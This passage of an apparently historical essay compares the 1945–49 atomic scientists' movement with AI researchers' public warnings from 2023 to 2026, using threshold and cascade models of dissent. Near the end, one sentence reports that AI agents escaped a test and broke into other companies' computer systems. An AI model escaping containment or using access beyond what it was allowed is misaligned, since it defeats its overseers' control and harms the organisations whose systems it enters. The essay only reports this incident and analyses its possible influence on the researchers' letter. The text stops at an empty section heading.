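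The scientists did not criticize Baruch in public. They urged citizens to support the report and left Oppenheimer, who had better connections, to argue privately. Many of them had at first trusted him on the May-Johnson bill too. This time they also feared that open criticism would hurt the negotiations. Richard Tolman, a physicist who became Baruch's science adviser in May, brought in Harold Urey, Morrison and Victor Weisskopf from the movement, but neither they nor Oppenheimer could stop Baruch from changing the plan.

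Baruch kept the Authority and added sanctions for violators, which no country could escape by using its veto in the Security Council. The United States would keep its bombs until it was satisfied that the controls worked. He also proposed bases where stocks of bombs would be kept ready for use against an aggressor. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, observed that these were "all too obviously pointed at the U.S.S.R."

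Baruch had some reason to want penalties that no country could veto. An agreement without penalties relies on good faith, and a country with a veto could block action against itself. But the veto mattered less than he thought. If a great power seized the Authority's plants, the others would have to go to war or let it happen, whatever the Council's voting rules. The original plan was mainly a way to give them warning. J. H. Rush, the Federation's secretary-treasurer, wrote in The Key Reporter (1947) that members supported the essential American proposals but thought the emphasis on the veto premature.

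Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries promise not to make, keep or use atomic weapons, and destroy any they had within three months. Only the United States had any, and Gromyko's proposal was vague about how to check that other countries were keeping the promise. His plan was close to the kind of agreement the American consultants had rejected in March.

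| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch plan | Soviet counterproposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safeguard | International ownership of dangerous activities | The same, plus sanctions | A promise not to make, keep or use bombs |
| Veto over punishment | Not addressed | Abolished | Kept |
| American bombs | Given up at a later stage | Kept until controls satisfied the United States | Destroyed within three months |

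By 25 June nine of the twelve countries on the UN Atomic Energy Commission supported Baruch, the Soviet Union and Poland opposed him, and the Netherlands was undecided. Baruch said the plan could not go ahead without his rule on the veto, and Gromyko said he could never accept it. On 1 July the United States began testing atomic bombs at Bikini, which made agreement harder.

The delegates' scientists did agree. Tolman, Bacher and Oppenheimer represented the United States on a technical subcommittee, which reported on 26 September that it saw no technical obstacle to effective control. Its members said they were not judging whether control was politically possible. The report drew heavily on the unclassified findings of Benedict's committee, and so indirectly on the studies that movement scientists had started in 1945. Baruch later called the subcommittee's agreement the first and almost the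 last time that the Soviet delegation agreed with the United States.

The talks then stalled. By March 1947 the American scientists' groups had nearly given up hope, but they kept quiet about it to avoid doing further harm. In the spring of 1948 the commission declared itself deadlocked.

Baruch made an unlikely agreement even less likely and made it easier for Gromyko to refuse, and many of the scientists blamed him for the failure. But the original plan had also let the Americans keep making bombs at the start, while the Soviet Union would have had to let an international body own and run its uranium mines. Stalin might well have refused those terms even with his veto intact. The scientists could do little about either government. In the fight over the McMahon bill, they could find out which congressmen would decide and send them telegrams from home, but they had no such way to put pressure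 on Moscow. Some of them still defended the March proposals after the first Soviet atomic test. The Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949) reports that a committee at its Brookhaven chapter wanted Washington to stop presenting its plan on a take-it-or-leave-it basis.

### Members, money and disagreement

Rush writes that eight scientists founded the Federation in a Washington hotel room on 1 November 1945, and that the site associations included about 90 per cent of the research scientists at the atomic laboratories. He also says the associations formed spontaneously, with little contact at first, which would fit a common shock better than a cascade. But he was writing two years later to persuade readers that the movement was respectable, and letters between sites in the autumn of 1945 show that contact soon followed.

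The later membership figures are not quite comparable. The press reported nearly 1,200 members in November 1945. In January 1946 Davies claimed that more than 1,500 project scientists and engineers supported the McMahon bill, but supporters were not necessarily members. That month, scientists from radar, rocket and biological warfare projects and from ordinary university laboratories joined the atomic groups in the wider Federation of American Scientists. The Federation reached about 3,000 members at its height, by Wittner's undated count, and an encyclopedia article, *Federation of American Scientists*, also puts the movement at roughly 3,000 scientists. In its own history, the Federation says it had grown to nearly 2,500 members by 1948.

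If the first of these totals is a true peak from before 1948, the Federation had lost about a sixth of its members. But the Federation describes the 1948 figure as growth, so it is unclear whether membership fell or rose. Even if the total held steady, people from the Manhattan Project could have left, since by then many members had never worked on it.

The decline is clearer in money and in confidence. The Federation had been in debt since the summer of 1946. The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, Einstein's fundraising group, had at least 15,000 donors, but by 1948 it could not agree on what to ask them to support. Some scientists wanted full world government, and others still trusted the United Nations. Urey was considering a limited world government of countries united against totalitarianism. Outside the movement, Edward Teller argued that if international control was unattainable,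 atomic scientists had to keep the country prepared for war. In April only eight of the Emergency Committee's twelve members signed a statement calling for more education and continued faith in the United Nations. Harold Oram, its fundraiser, thought it wrong to collect money without a clear purpose, and the committee stopped its appeals that June. Without its grants, one of the movement's educational bodies closed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Newsletter* (1948) had already asked in February whether anyone really needed an active Federation and whether the struggle was worth the effort.

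### Loyalty and the cost of speaking

Thomas's attack in July 1946 frightened Higinbotham, then the Federation's chairman, though it did not stop the McMahon bill. In a memo to colleagues on 18 July, he worried about FBI surveillance and the possible destruction of the Federation. He began watching other members for signs of communist views, and distanced himself from suspect groups when he spoke at their meetings.

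On 26 July, the day Congress passed the bill, two of the Federation's leaders went to see the Attorney General, Tom Clark. The historian Jessica Wang, who studied the FBI's files, assumes they were Higinbotham and Rush. According to an informer's report, one of them said he feared communists were getting positions in the organisation to take it over. Clark offered to check any names they gave him, but they apparently never gave him any.

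Two days later the National Committee on Atomic Information, the movement's partnership with civilian groups, dismissed its director, Daniel Melcher. Its leaders said publicly that they wanted someone better qualified and better known. Weeks earlier, Melcher had complained that he was a victim of red-baiting. Thirteen of the fourteen staff resigned when he left. Condon left the Emergency Committee on 5 August. He told Einstein that he was neither approving nor disapproving of the dismissal, though the timing suggests otherwise.

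The movement was under surveillance. Drueding, following Wang, says the informers ranged from scientists to cab drivers, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Early FAS and the FBI* describes a large stack of FBI folders from the federation's early years. From 1947 on, scientists who had been active in the movement or in other left-wing causes found it harder to get the security clearances their jobs required.

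The best-known case was that of Condon, who ran the National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory. The House Un-American Activities Committee, whose counsel had written the report on Oak Ridge, pursued him over accusations that he associated with spies. It never proved him guilty, but the suspicion followed him for the rest of his career. A junior chemist, who had neither fame nor a senior government post, could see that they had not protected Condon.

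Under the wartime rules, a careful scientist could avoid trouble by not revealing secrets, but after these investigations began he could lose his clearance over his friends or opinions even if he had revealed nothing. A. N. Richards, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, warned Congress in 1949 that FBI files included hearsay and that officials might disqualify someone for "a leaning" or an association. In threshold terms, these scientists' private concern may not have changed, but many would now have needed more colleagues to speak out before they did.

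Fear was only one reason the movement shrank. The scientists had no single bill to fight after August 1946, the United Nations talks gave them little to do, and the Emergency Committee stopped raising money because its members disagreed. But people inside the movement also became more cautious. By 1949 some of them were reproaching each other for speaking outside their field, the same complaint Arthur Compton had made in October 1945.

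A dispute that year shows the harm this caution could do. Members of Congress charged that two students on Atomic Energy Commission fellowships were communists, and demanded loyalty checks even for research that involved no secrets. Lilienthal refused at first. The Federation endorsed his position on 17 May, the day after he testified, but admitted in its newsletters (Federation of American Scientists, 1949) that he had "virtually no support from scientists or educators" when he needed it. He gave way and announced that fellows would have to take a loyalty oath and sign a statement that they were not communists. Many scientists, including some Federation leaders, decided only later that he had been right to refuse. By the end of the month at least seven chapters had met to organise letters to Washington, too late to prevent the oath.

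## What lowered the scientists' thresholds

In the last months of 1945, scientists were bold enough to form associations at most of the large laboratories, contradict the War Department and lobby Congress, though by 1949 most were too cautious to support Lilienthal when he needed them. Several changes in 1945 could have made them bolder. Germany surrendered, the bombs fell on Japan, the army released some of its secrets, universities began competing for physicists again, and Congress took up a bill that threatened the scientists' own research. Many scientists also lost faith in the men who spoke for them, and the project had given them colleagues at other sites whom they could telephone. Each change should have affected different people at different times, so comparing dates and laboratories can at least weaken some of these explanations.

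### Germany's defeat and remorse

If Germany's defeat made scientists speak out, those who had joined the project out of fear of Hitler should have spoken first, and they should have done so at every site within weeks of the surrender in May 1945. Something like this happened at Chicago, a little early. Franck and Szilard, both refugees from Europe, took their worries to Washington that spring. Kimball Smith (1976), in *Case study*, also links the change of mood at the Met Lab to Germany's approaching defeat.

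Los Alamos had refugees too, including Weisskopf and Teller, but apart from Rotblat nobody left on moral grounds. Germany's surrender ought to have mattered a great deal there because, as far as the scientists knew, they had been building the bomb for use against Germany. David Hawkins, the laboratory's wartime historian, says in IEER's *Always the target* that they did not know officials had apparently rejected Germany as a first target in May 1943.

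But that spring they were working harder than ever. Thorpe (2006), in *Oppenheimer*, describes a committee that Oppenheimer set up in March 1945 to hold every group to a strict schedule. McAllister Hull, a soldier who oversaw the casting of the bomb's explosive parts, lived at his work site for three or four weeks before the July test, sleeping on his desk. Weisskopf recalled that as he became absorbed in the daily work, "any misgivings that we had at the start began to fade". Germany's defeat removed a reason for silence mostly for people who had time to think about it, and even they wrote to officials rather than newspapers.

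If remorse over the bombings had lowered the scientists' thresholds, the movement should have started later than it did, after 6 August. Remorse should also have been strongest at Los Alamos, where people had designed the bombs and helped choose the cities, and the scientists' appeals should have dwelt on the Japanese dead. According to Time's *The Atomic Age*, the scientists "talked and acted as if they were the world's guilty men". Some did feel guilty. Robert Wilson said that the news of the suffering in Hiroshima changed his life.

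Thorpe calls the idea of collective guilt a misconception. He cites the physicist Freeman Dyson, who met young veterans of the project at Cornell in the late 1940s and thought they had no sense of guilt, because Los Alamos had been "a great lark" for them. Dyson may have missed what they kept to themselves, but other evidence also suggests that remorse was not the main motive. The Chicago dissenters had objected before the bombs were dropped. Oppenheimer, who told Truman that he had blood on his hands, stayed out of the movement. What the scientists wrote also fits fear of another war better than guilt about the last one, since the ruined city they described to the public was usually American.

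### Secrecy, jobs and the bill

If secrecy had been the main obstacle, people who were already worried should have spoken in public soon after the army published the Smyth report. They did speak to each other. On 7 September the Los Alamos association finished its statement on international control, and almost all the laboratory's civilian scientists signed it. The signatures gave each of them good evidence that nearly everyone else agreed, which should have ended any pluralistic ignorance inside the laboratory.

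But the association did not publish the statement. Its members gave it to Oppenheimer to get it cleared, and the War Department classified it. When Weisskopf asked whether they could send the newspapers a purely political statement instead, Oppenheimer said this would be a breach of faith with the administration and threatened to give up his work in Washington if they did. The members agreed to wait until the President had announced his policy. The general feeling, according to Thorpe, was that "as long as Oppie was our voice, we leave everything up to him".

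Rather than wait, Wilson wrote his own version of the statement and mailed it to the *New York Times*, which printed it on the front page. He considered this a serious violation of security, but nobody ever questioned his right to do it. Thorpe's account places the letter before the President's message of 3 October, so Wilson may have broken the public silence before the Chicago group did. If fear of punishment had been holding his colleagues back, his example should have brought some of them to their thresholds, but nobody in Thorpe's account copied him, and the association went on waiting for Oppenheimer.

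The return of university jobs would have made scientists less dependent on the army, but the associations formed while their members still worked in the laboratories. If job offers had lowered the scientists' thresholds, those with firm offers should have spoken first, and the associations should have grown as people left. Oppenheimer, who had perhaps the best prospects, was also among the most guarded. In Nuclear Museum's *Alice Kimball Smith's Interview*, Smith remembered that he had ten or twelve tempting offers, including ones from Columbia and Harvard. It is much less clear how many junior chemists had offers that October. Some who did may have felt safer, but jobs would not explain why Chicago opposed the bill before Los Alamos did.

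The May-Johnson bill is a better candidate. If it lowered the scientists' thresholds, protests should have started soon after 3 October, come mainly from people whose research the new commission would control, and focused mainly on secrecy and penalties. The organised protests started within about a week, and Time reported that scientists disliked the bill's emphasis on secrecy. But the Los Alamos association formed almost five weeks before the bill, and people in Chicago had worried about an arms race since 1944.

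Many scientists also kept campaigning after the bill failed, on subjects that had little to do with their own work. Inkstick's *Manhattan Project scientists believed the way we get out alive* describes four scientists at Oak Ridge who wrote to 154 leaders in science, culture and politics for advice on setting up a world government. They received more than 100 replies and finished a report in 1947. They are unlikely to have done this to protect their laboratories. The bill gave the scientists a deadline and something definite to oppose, but it threatened physicists at Los Alamos about as much as those in Chicago.

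### Lost trust and the network that spread it

Trust better explains the difference between those two laboratories. If scientists kept quiet because they relied on Oppenheimer, Compton, Fermi and Lawrence, the junior staff should have spoken up once they thought these four had failed them. Staff at the laboratory with the most trusted leader should have spoken up last.

In Chicago, trust was low before anyone saw the bill. The chemical company DuPont had taken over plutonium production, and Thorpe writes that the Met Lab's scientists resented its management so much that they trusted the project's leaders less in general. At Los Alamos, trust was so high that the association's leaders initially supported the bill. Oppenheimer brought them a copy from Washington on 7 October. The executive committee's members disliked it when the session began, but by the end they had voted unanimously to endorse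 it.

The Chicago group met to discuss the bill two days later, and Herbert Anderson wrote his letter about his shaken confidence on 11 October. By 16 October William Higinbotham was telling Chicago that Los Alamos had reached no unanimity. The bill and the danger of an arms race had not changed in those nine days, but people at Los Alamos had now heard from Chicago. This is strong evidence that scientists influenced each other, although the committee may never have spoken for the whole membership, and some people may have changed their minds by reading the penalties themselves.

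The army had created many of the connections these messages travelled along. Garisto points out that it connected scientists as never before by grouping them in a few laboratories. If this network explains the movement, people inside it should have organised before people outside, and mostly they did. The Pasadena group, for example, published its letter in November. The scientists had also had an earlier network. In 1938 the American Association of Scientific Workers, a political body that was almost a trade union, had founded a chapter in Boston. It splintered after the Nazi-Soviet pact, but it must have left some of its members with experience of organising.

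The network helps explain how fast opinions spread, but not which ones people adopted, since it carried Oppenheimer's requests for patience as well as the Chicago scientists' protests.

### Four laboratories compared

The four sites differed in several ways at once. Berkeley is the least documented of them.

| | Chicago | Oak Ridge | Los Alamos | Berkeley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Compton in charge; Franck and Szilard led the dissent | Army headquarters on site; no scientist with Oppenheimer's standing stands out | Oppenheimer, whom most of the staff trusted | Lawrence, a member of the Scientific Panel |
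| Workload in early 1945 | Main problems solved | Uranium plants in production; the researchers' load is unclear | A rush until the July test | Unclear |
| Political association | September 1945 | 1944 or early 1945 by one recollection, otherwise after Hiroshima | 30 August 1945 | None in Thorpe's list of the first groups |
| Position on the bill | Opposed from about 9 October | Opposed by 18 October | Committee endorsed it on 7 October; members divided by 16 October | Lawrence endorsed it; the staff's view is unclear |

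Workload could explain the wartime difference between Chicago and Los Alamos, and why the Los Alamos staff organised within weeks of the rush ending in August. It does not explain why Los Alamos was still slower than Chicago to oppose the bill in October, when its staff were no longer overworked.

Historians disagree about which laboratory had the stricter rules. Thorpe thinks Chicago's scientists dissented partly because they were free of the extreme restrictions at Los Alamos, while Drueding traces their distrust of the army to Chicago's own compartmentalization. Both can be right, because Los Alamos put more restrictions on people's private lives and Chicago put more on what they could say at work. So the comparison cannot show whether strict secrecy discourages dissent or provokes it. Perhaps secrecy does both at different times.

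Thorpe also offers the explanation that the Met Lab belonged to a university and kept the habits of academic research. Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley is a useful test of this explanation because it shared both traits, yet it is missing from Thorpe's list, which does include a group at Columbia. Gosling names Lawrence among those who found the bill acceptable and places the complaints at the Met Lab and Oak Ridge. The Berkeley staff may have been kept quiet by Lawrence's influence, as the Los Alamos staff were by Oppenheimer's, or by the memory of what happened to suspected spies at Berkeley during the war. Or they may have protested in ways that historians of the movement had less reason to record.

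### How historians explain the movement

In an interview, Alice Kimball Smith, who wrote the standard history of the movement, traced the scientists' interest in international control partly to the Met Lab and partly to Bohr, whose thinking Oppenheimer passed on. On this view, the movement grew out of wartime ideas that people could act on once the war was over. Smith knew many of the people involved. She moved to Los Alamos in 1943, when her husband joined the project, and was assistant editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* from 1946 to 1948, according to the Nuclear Museum.

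Drueding says that Smith's book rests on the movement's own correspondence and is uncritical of everybody involved. She objects most to Smith's picture of Oppenheimer as a helpful elder statesman, since he had repeatedly tried to quieten the protesters. Smith was indebted to Oppenheimer because, when she thought her book was finished, he showed her his papers on Bohr's approaches to Roosevelt and Churchill, which only one other historian had seen. Smith's loyalties probably matter little for the dates, which the letters establish, but as a former editor of the *Bulletin* she would be readier than an outsider to believe that scientists acted from conscience and not to protect their field.

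Donald Strickland's *Scientists in Politics* (1968) emphasizes emotion more, at least in the passage that Garisto quotes. Strickland wrote that the scientists reacted to the use of the bomb "first with elation and then with remorse" and felt a civic duty to educate the country. This sequence fits Los Alamos better than Chicago, where scientists had already written a report and a petition out of civic duty before Hiroshima.

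Jessica Wang was more interested in why the scientists gained and then lost influence. Physics World's *Atomic secrets and the red scare*, a review of her 1999 book, says that in her account the Federation succeeded because its members organised public and political support and openly claimed a right to be heard as experts. Later, under pressure from anticommunists, scientists turned to private negotiation for limited goals and gave up most of their influence. Oppenheimer had also relied on private influence in the autumn of 1945, with poor results.

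Later writers have paid more attention to institutions. Thorpe thinks the end of the war disrupted a system in which the staff deferred to Oppenheimer, who lent his authority to the project's leadership. *Organizational Dynamics of Atomic Scientists*, a thesis from the University of Washington, argues that wartime dissent failed because scientists had no formal channels to the people making decisions, and that national organisations gave them influence after the war. This explanation does not require scientists to have become braver, but it explains their success better than it explains their decision to speak, since Franck and Szilard spoke up before they had a formal channel.

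Moore (2007) argues in *Disrupting Science* that scientists who challenged their profession's ties to the military were responding not only to their consciences but also to changes in how science was funded and organised, and to political movements among other Americans. Most of her cases come from the 1950s and later. In 1945 the order was partly reversed, because scientists started the campaign and unions and women's organisations joined it later.

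### Ten invented scientists

Drueding writes that because of the bomb, many people publicly announced concerns that a few had held in private. That could describe a cascade or a common shock. The two can be hard to tell apart afterwards, as an invented example shows.

Suppose ten scientists work in one laboratory, and each checks once a week whether enough colleagues have spoken to meet his threshold. Scientist A will speak even if no one else has, and Scientist J will never speak. The last three columns show the week in which each person speaks under three scenarios.

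| Scientist | Threshold | Cascade | Common shock | Small shock, then cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| F | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| G | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| H | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| I | 8 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| J | Never | Never | Never | Never |

In the cascade, A speaks first, B and C follow a week later, and nine people have spoken by week 6. In the common shock, terrible news makes everyone except J willing to speak alone, so all nine speak in the first week.

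For the small shock, suppose A is slightly more timid and starts with a threshold of 1. Nobody speaks until an event lowers everyone's threshold except J's by one. A, B and C are then willing to speak unprompted, and their example brings in the other six by week 4.

Nine people speak in every case, so a historian who knew only the total could not tell which story was true. The order in which they spoke would help, but the best test would be to rerun events with A silent. Nobody would speak in the cascade, while the other eight would still speak after the common shock. The same eight would also speak after the small shock, though the last of them would do so a week later. In that case, a historian would have to silence A, B and C together to find out how much the others depended on them.

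### How far the cascade explanation goes

The associations seem to have formed mostly in response to a common shock. Los Alamos organised in August and Chicago in September, both after the news of Hiroshima. The groups were not fully independent, but that news and the end of the war and its rush of work would probably have produced an association in each place even if the others had done nothing.

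The October protests look more like the small shock followed by a cascade. Congress received the bill, the scientists who trusted the leadership least objected first, and others joined after hearing from them. Los Alamos moved from its committee's endorsement to open disagreement within days of Anderson's letter. But Wilson's letter to the *New York Times* doesn't fit this reading well. He spoke publicly, many of his colleagues knew him, and nobody punished him, yet the laboratory stayed quiet. Whether these scientists still believed Oppenheimer was speaking for them seems to have mattered more than how many people had spoken.

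Deliberate organising explains several things that neither model does. The jump in attendance at the Los Alamos meetings in late August followed an invitation to every scientist and engineer in the laboratory, though on a graph it might look like a cascade. The founders also intended from the start that the association would speak for its members. Their manifesto, which SNAC's *Association of Los Alamos Scientists* quotes, promised a forum through which members' views could be "publicly and authoritatively expressed".

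The organisers soon had a newsletter as well. Its first issue, *The Los Alamos News Letter, October 25, 1945*, described the association's committees and membership. The newsletter came out weekly with news of atomic energy policy and the association's work, according to New Mexico Archives Online's *Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory Collection*.

In a threshold model, people decide whether to act only by how many others already have. The organisers also made acting less risky and easier. A statement with hundreds of names on it exposes each signer much less than a letter like Wilson's. A chemist who would never have gone to Washington alone could take his turn at an office the Federation was already running. Organising also explains why the campaign survived February 1946, when the spy news stopped most of the letters from the public. If the movement had depended only on people watching each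 other, it should have shrunk quickly once speaking became less popular. Organisation also helps explain the scientists' silence in September, since Oppenheimer worked hard to keep Los Alamos quiet.

A sceptic could object, with Granovetter, that thresholds inferred from the order in which people spoke explain nothing. One answer is to predict who would speak in October from what people had done by July, which works reasonably well. Szilard and Rabinowitch, who had served on Franck's committee, and David Hill, who had signed Szilard's petition, were all early public voices. But the test shows only that some people were consistently readier to speak than others, and they might have spoken whatever their colleagues did.

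Seniority is a poor predictor of who protested. Fame and tenure should have protected the members of the Scientific Panel if they spoke out, but apart from Compton's objections to the bill, they did little to help the protest. After meeting Oppenheimer in mid-October, Henry Wallace wrote in his diary that he seemed to feel "that the destruction of the entire human race was imminent". That same week, Oppenheimer was defending the bill in Congress. He believed that he could do more good in private, and his choice depended on who was listening to him. It is doubtful that any number of protesting colleagues would have changed his mind, so it would be misleading to say that he had a high threshold.

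The scientists who never spoke are the hardest to explain, because Smith's book draws on the letters of people who organised, and those who returned to their research had little reason to write about why they stayed out of politics. Even by the press's high estimate of the Federation's membership, more than a hundred of the project's scientific workers did not join. Some may have been afraid, some may have favoured a large American arsenal, and some may have been tired. The September statement at Los Alamos helps a little, because it included the views of people who left no other record. But it covered only civilians, so it can't be used to judge what soldiers such as Hull thought.

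Even the authorities had trouble finding out what quiet people thought. In September 1944 William Parsons, the navy captain in charge of turning the bomb into a usable weapon, warned Groves about "tender souls" who hoped nobody would ever have to use the bomb in battle. He was pleased to report he had not encountered this hope at Los Alamos "in its expressed form".

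## AI researchers' public warnings, 2023 to 2026

At the start of 2023, anyone watching the field of AI could judge the researchers' worries only by what they said aloud, as was true for Parsons at Los Alamos in 1944. That March, some of them signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in work on any AI more powerful than GPT-4, the newest model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The pause did not happen, though Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known academics in the field, supported the letter. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* lists Elon Musk as the only head of an AI company who supported it.

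On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that said "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*. TIME reported that they included the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement included no specific measures, unlike an earlier letter that would have stopped the companies' work and that most company heads had not signed.

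Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called the statement a "coming out" for some leaders of the industry. He said that even people in the field wrongly believed there were only a handful of "doomers", while "many people privately would express concerns about these things". This is a claim of pluralistic ignorance, which Hendrycks, as the organiser, had an interest in making. An earlier survey supports part of it. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 poll of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts. The typical respondent put a 5 per cent chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Private concern therefore existed before either letter, but the poll does not show whether the researchers knew this about each other.

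Critics doubted the signers' motives. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" and said it distracted people from existing harms such as exploited labour and stolen data. The writer Douglas Rushkoff thought the companies were bluffing. A chief executive may well gain by calling his product powerful enough to end the world, and signing carried little risk for him. But self-interest of this kind does not explain the pause letter, whose academic supporters had asked the companies to stop.

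### Exit agreements and the right to warn

Employees who wanted to criticise their own company had more to lose. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign an agreement never to disparage the company, even though refusing put at risk nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that OpenAI backed down once the press covered the story, and that the law had offered him little protection.

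Agreements like this hide private concern. A former employee who says nothing may be content or may be honoring a contract, and his old colleagues can't tell which. The agreements also silence the people who would otherwise find it easiest to speak, because they no longer have a job to lose.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and The Hill also lists Anthropic. Six of the thirteen did not give their names. They argued that, without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise their concerns only with the companies. They wanted companies to stop using agreements that barred criticism about risks,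 and to support "a culture of open criticism".

The signers also pointed out a gap in the law. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, but building a dangerous AI system was not illegal, so an employee who correctly warned about one could still have no protection.

### A proposed ban, and protection for whistleblowers

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, published a much stronger demand. Its signers called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that would far surpass people at almost every mental task. They wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported developing it. Unlike the six-month pause proposed in 2023, this ban had no end date. Several leading companies were trying to build AI smarter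 than people, so any of their employees who signed were asking their employer to give up one of its main goals.

Lawmakers had meanwhile taken up the narrower problem of protecting employees who speak out. On 15 May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors from retaliation for disclosing an "AI violation" or a security vulnerability, such as a lapse that might let a foreign organisation steal AI technology. An "AI violation" includes breaking federal law and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public.

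That last provision would fill part of the gap that the Right to Warn signers described, because the danger would not have to be illegal. An employee would need only a reasonable belief that the conduct fell under the Act. The bill may not help someone who complains that the whole industry is moving too fast, because that is hard to describe as one company's failure to respond to a specific danger.

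California moved faster than Congress and passed an AI safety law with whistleblower protections. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualified and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Such a law could leave some employees worse off if they speak out because they wrongly believe it covers them.

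In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex, and that her departure was unrelated to her objections. She denies the discrimination. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove a firing like this was retaliation, and think this uncertainty discourages others at the company from speaking up. They are campaigning for a stronger law, but their point holds even if this firing was not retaliation, because colleagues deciding whether to raise a concern still have to consider that it might have been.

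### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". ("Frontier" is the industry's word for the most advanced AI.) *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reprints the short statement in full. The signers wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anybody could understand or control. They said that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world had no tools for a collective slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

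Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but any company that slows down alone falls behind the others. This is why the signers went to the government instead of their own managers.

Some news reports made the request sound stronger than it was. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, wrote for CNN that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, was more exact, describing tools for slowing down "if it ever becomes necessary". Mowshowitz thinks the wording was skilful. The drafters asked only for preparation, used the word "pacing" where earlier campaigners had used "pause",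 and did not spell out the worst dangers. People could therefore sign even if they disagreed about how bad the risks were or whether it was time to slow down.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a GitHub user's copy of the public list of signers, made on the day the list came out. The list had 1,134 entries, 867 named and 267 anonymous.

| Employer | Signers on 28 July 2026 | Share of all signers |
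|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

Many of them were senior figures, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and several of Anthropic's other founders. Altman did not sign, according to AFP's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026).

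Google employs far more people than Anthropic, so a much smaller share of its staff signed. This doesn't necessarily mean they were less worried, because most people at Google do not work on frontier AI, and the petition may have reached fewer of those who do. Business Report's *AI's race to the future faces a new question*, which summarises an earlier Bloomberg story, says employees were circulating the petition at OpenAI and Anthropic, and it was also reaching employees of Google DeepMind.

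Most of the names appeared at once because employees had circulated the petition before publication. Mowshowitz gave the total as 1,224 a day after the launch, about 92 per cent of the 1,324 that Willison had by 2 August. If many employees had been waiting for a thousand colleagues to sign publicly before they signed, the list should have grown much more after 28 July. A cascade could still have happened before publication, when people could ask their friends whether they had signed. The published list doesn't show whether it did, because it gives no signing dates and seems to put the best-known people first.

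Two of the signers gave a reason for signing that comes from the theory of collective action. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that the companies might need ways to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination would become possible once people in China, in the United States and at the companies could all see that the others also wanted to slow down. A joint public list can create this kind of knowledge much as an open meeting can. Klingner's hope was far from being realized, though, because the signers were employees of frontier companies asking one government for help, and Beijing was free to ignore them.

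### Did the July incidents prompt the letter?

A week before the statement came out, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a test and broken into other companies' computer systems. The timing alone does not show that the disclosure led to the statement.

The idea behind the statement was older. *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, by Metz and Ghaffary, notes that Anthropic had argued in June that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause dangerous AI work. In his comment on the list, Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic linked to an essay on restraining AI development that he had published in March. The statement is about automated AI research and does not mention the break-in. Of the seventy signers who left public comments, only Walker Smith of Meta cited the break-in, calling it "a clear and undeniable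 warning sign".

However, the incident may have persuaded people to sign a petition that was already written, and signers did not have to give their reasons. Altman, who runs the company where it happened, said it was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", and was a little surprised that more people hadn't reacted the same way. Press reports that employees were circulating the petition appeared only after the disclosure, so they do not show how many people had signed before then.

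### What the signers disagreed about

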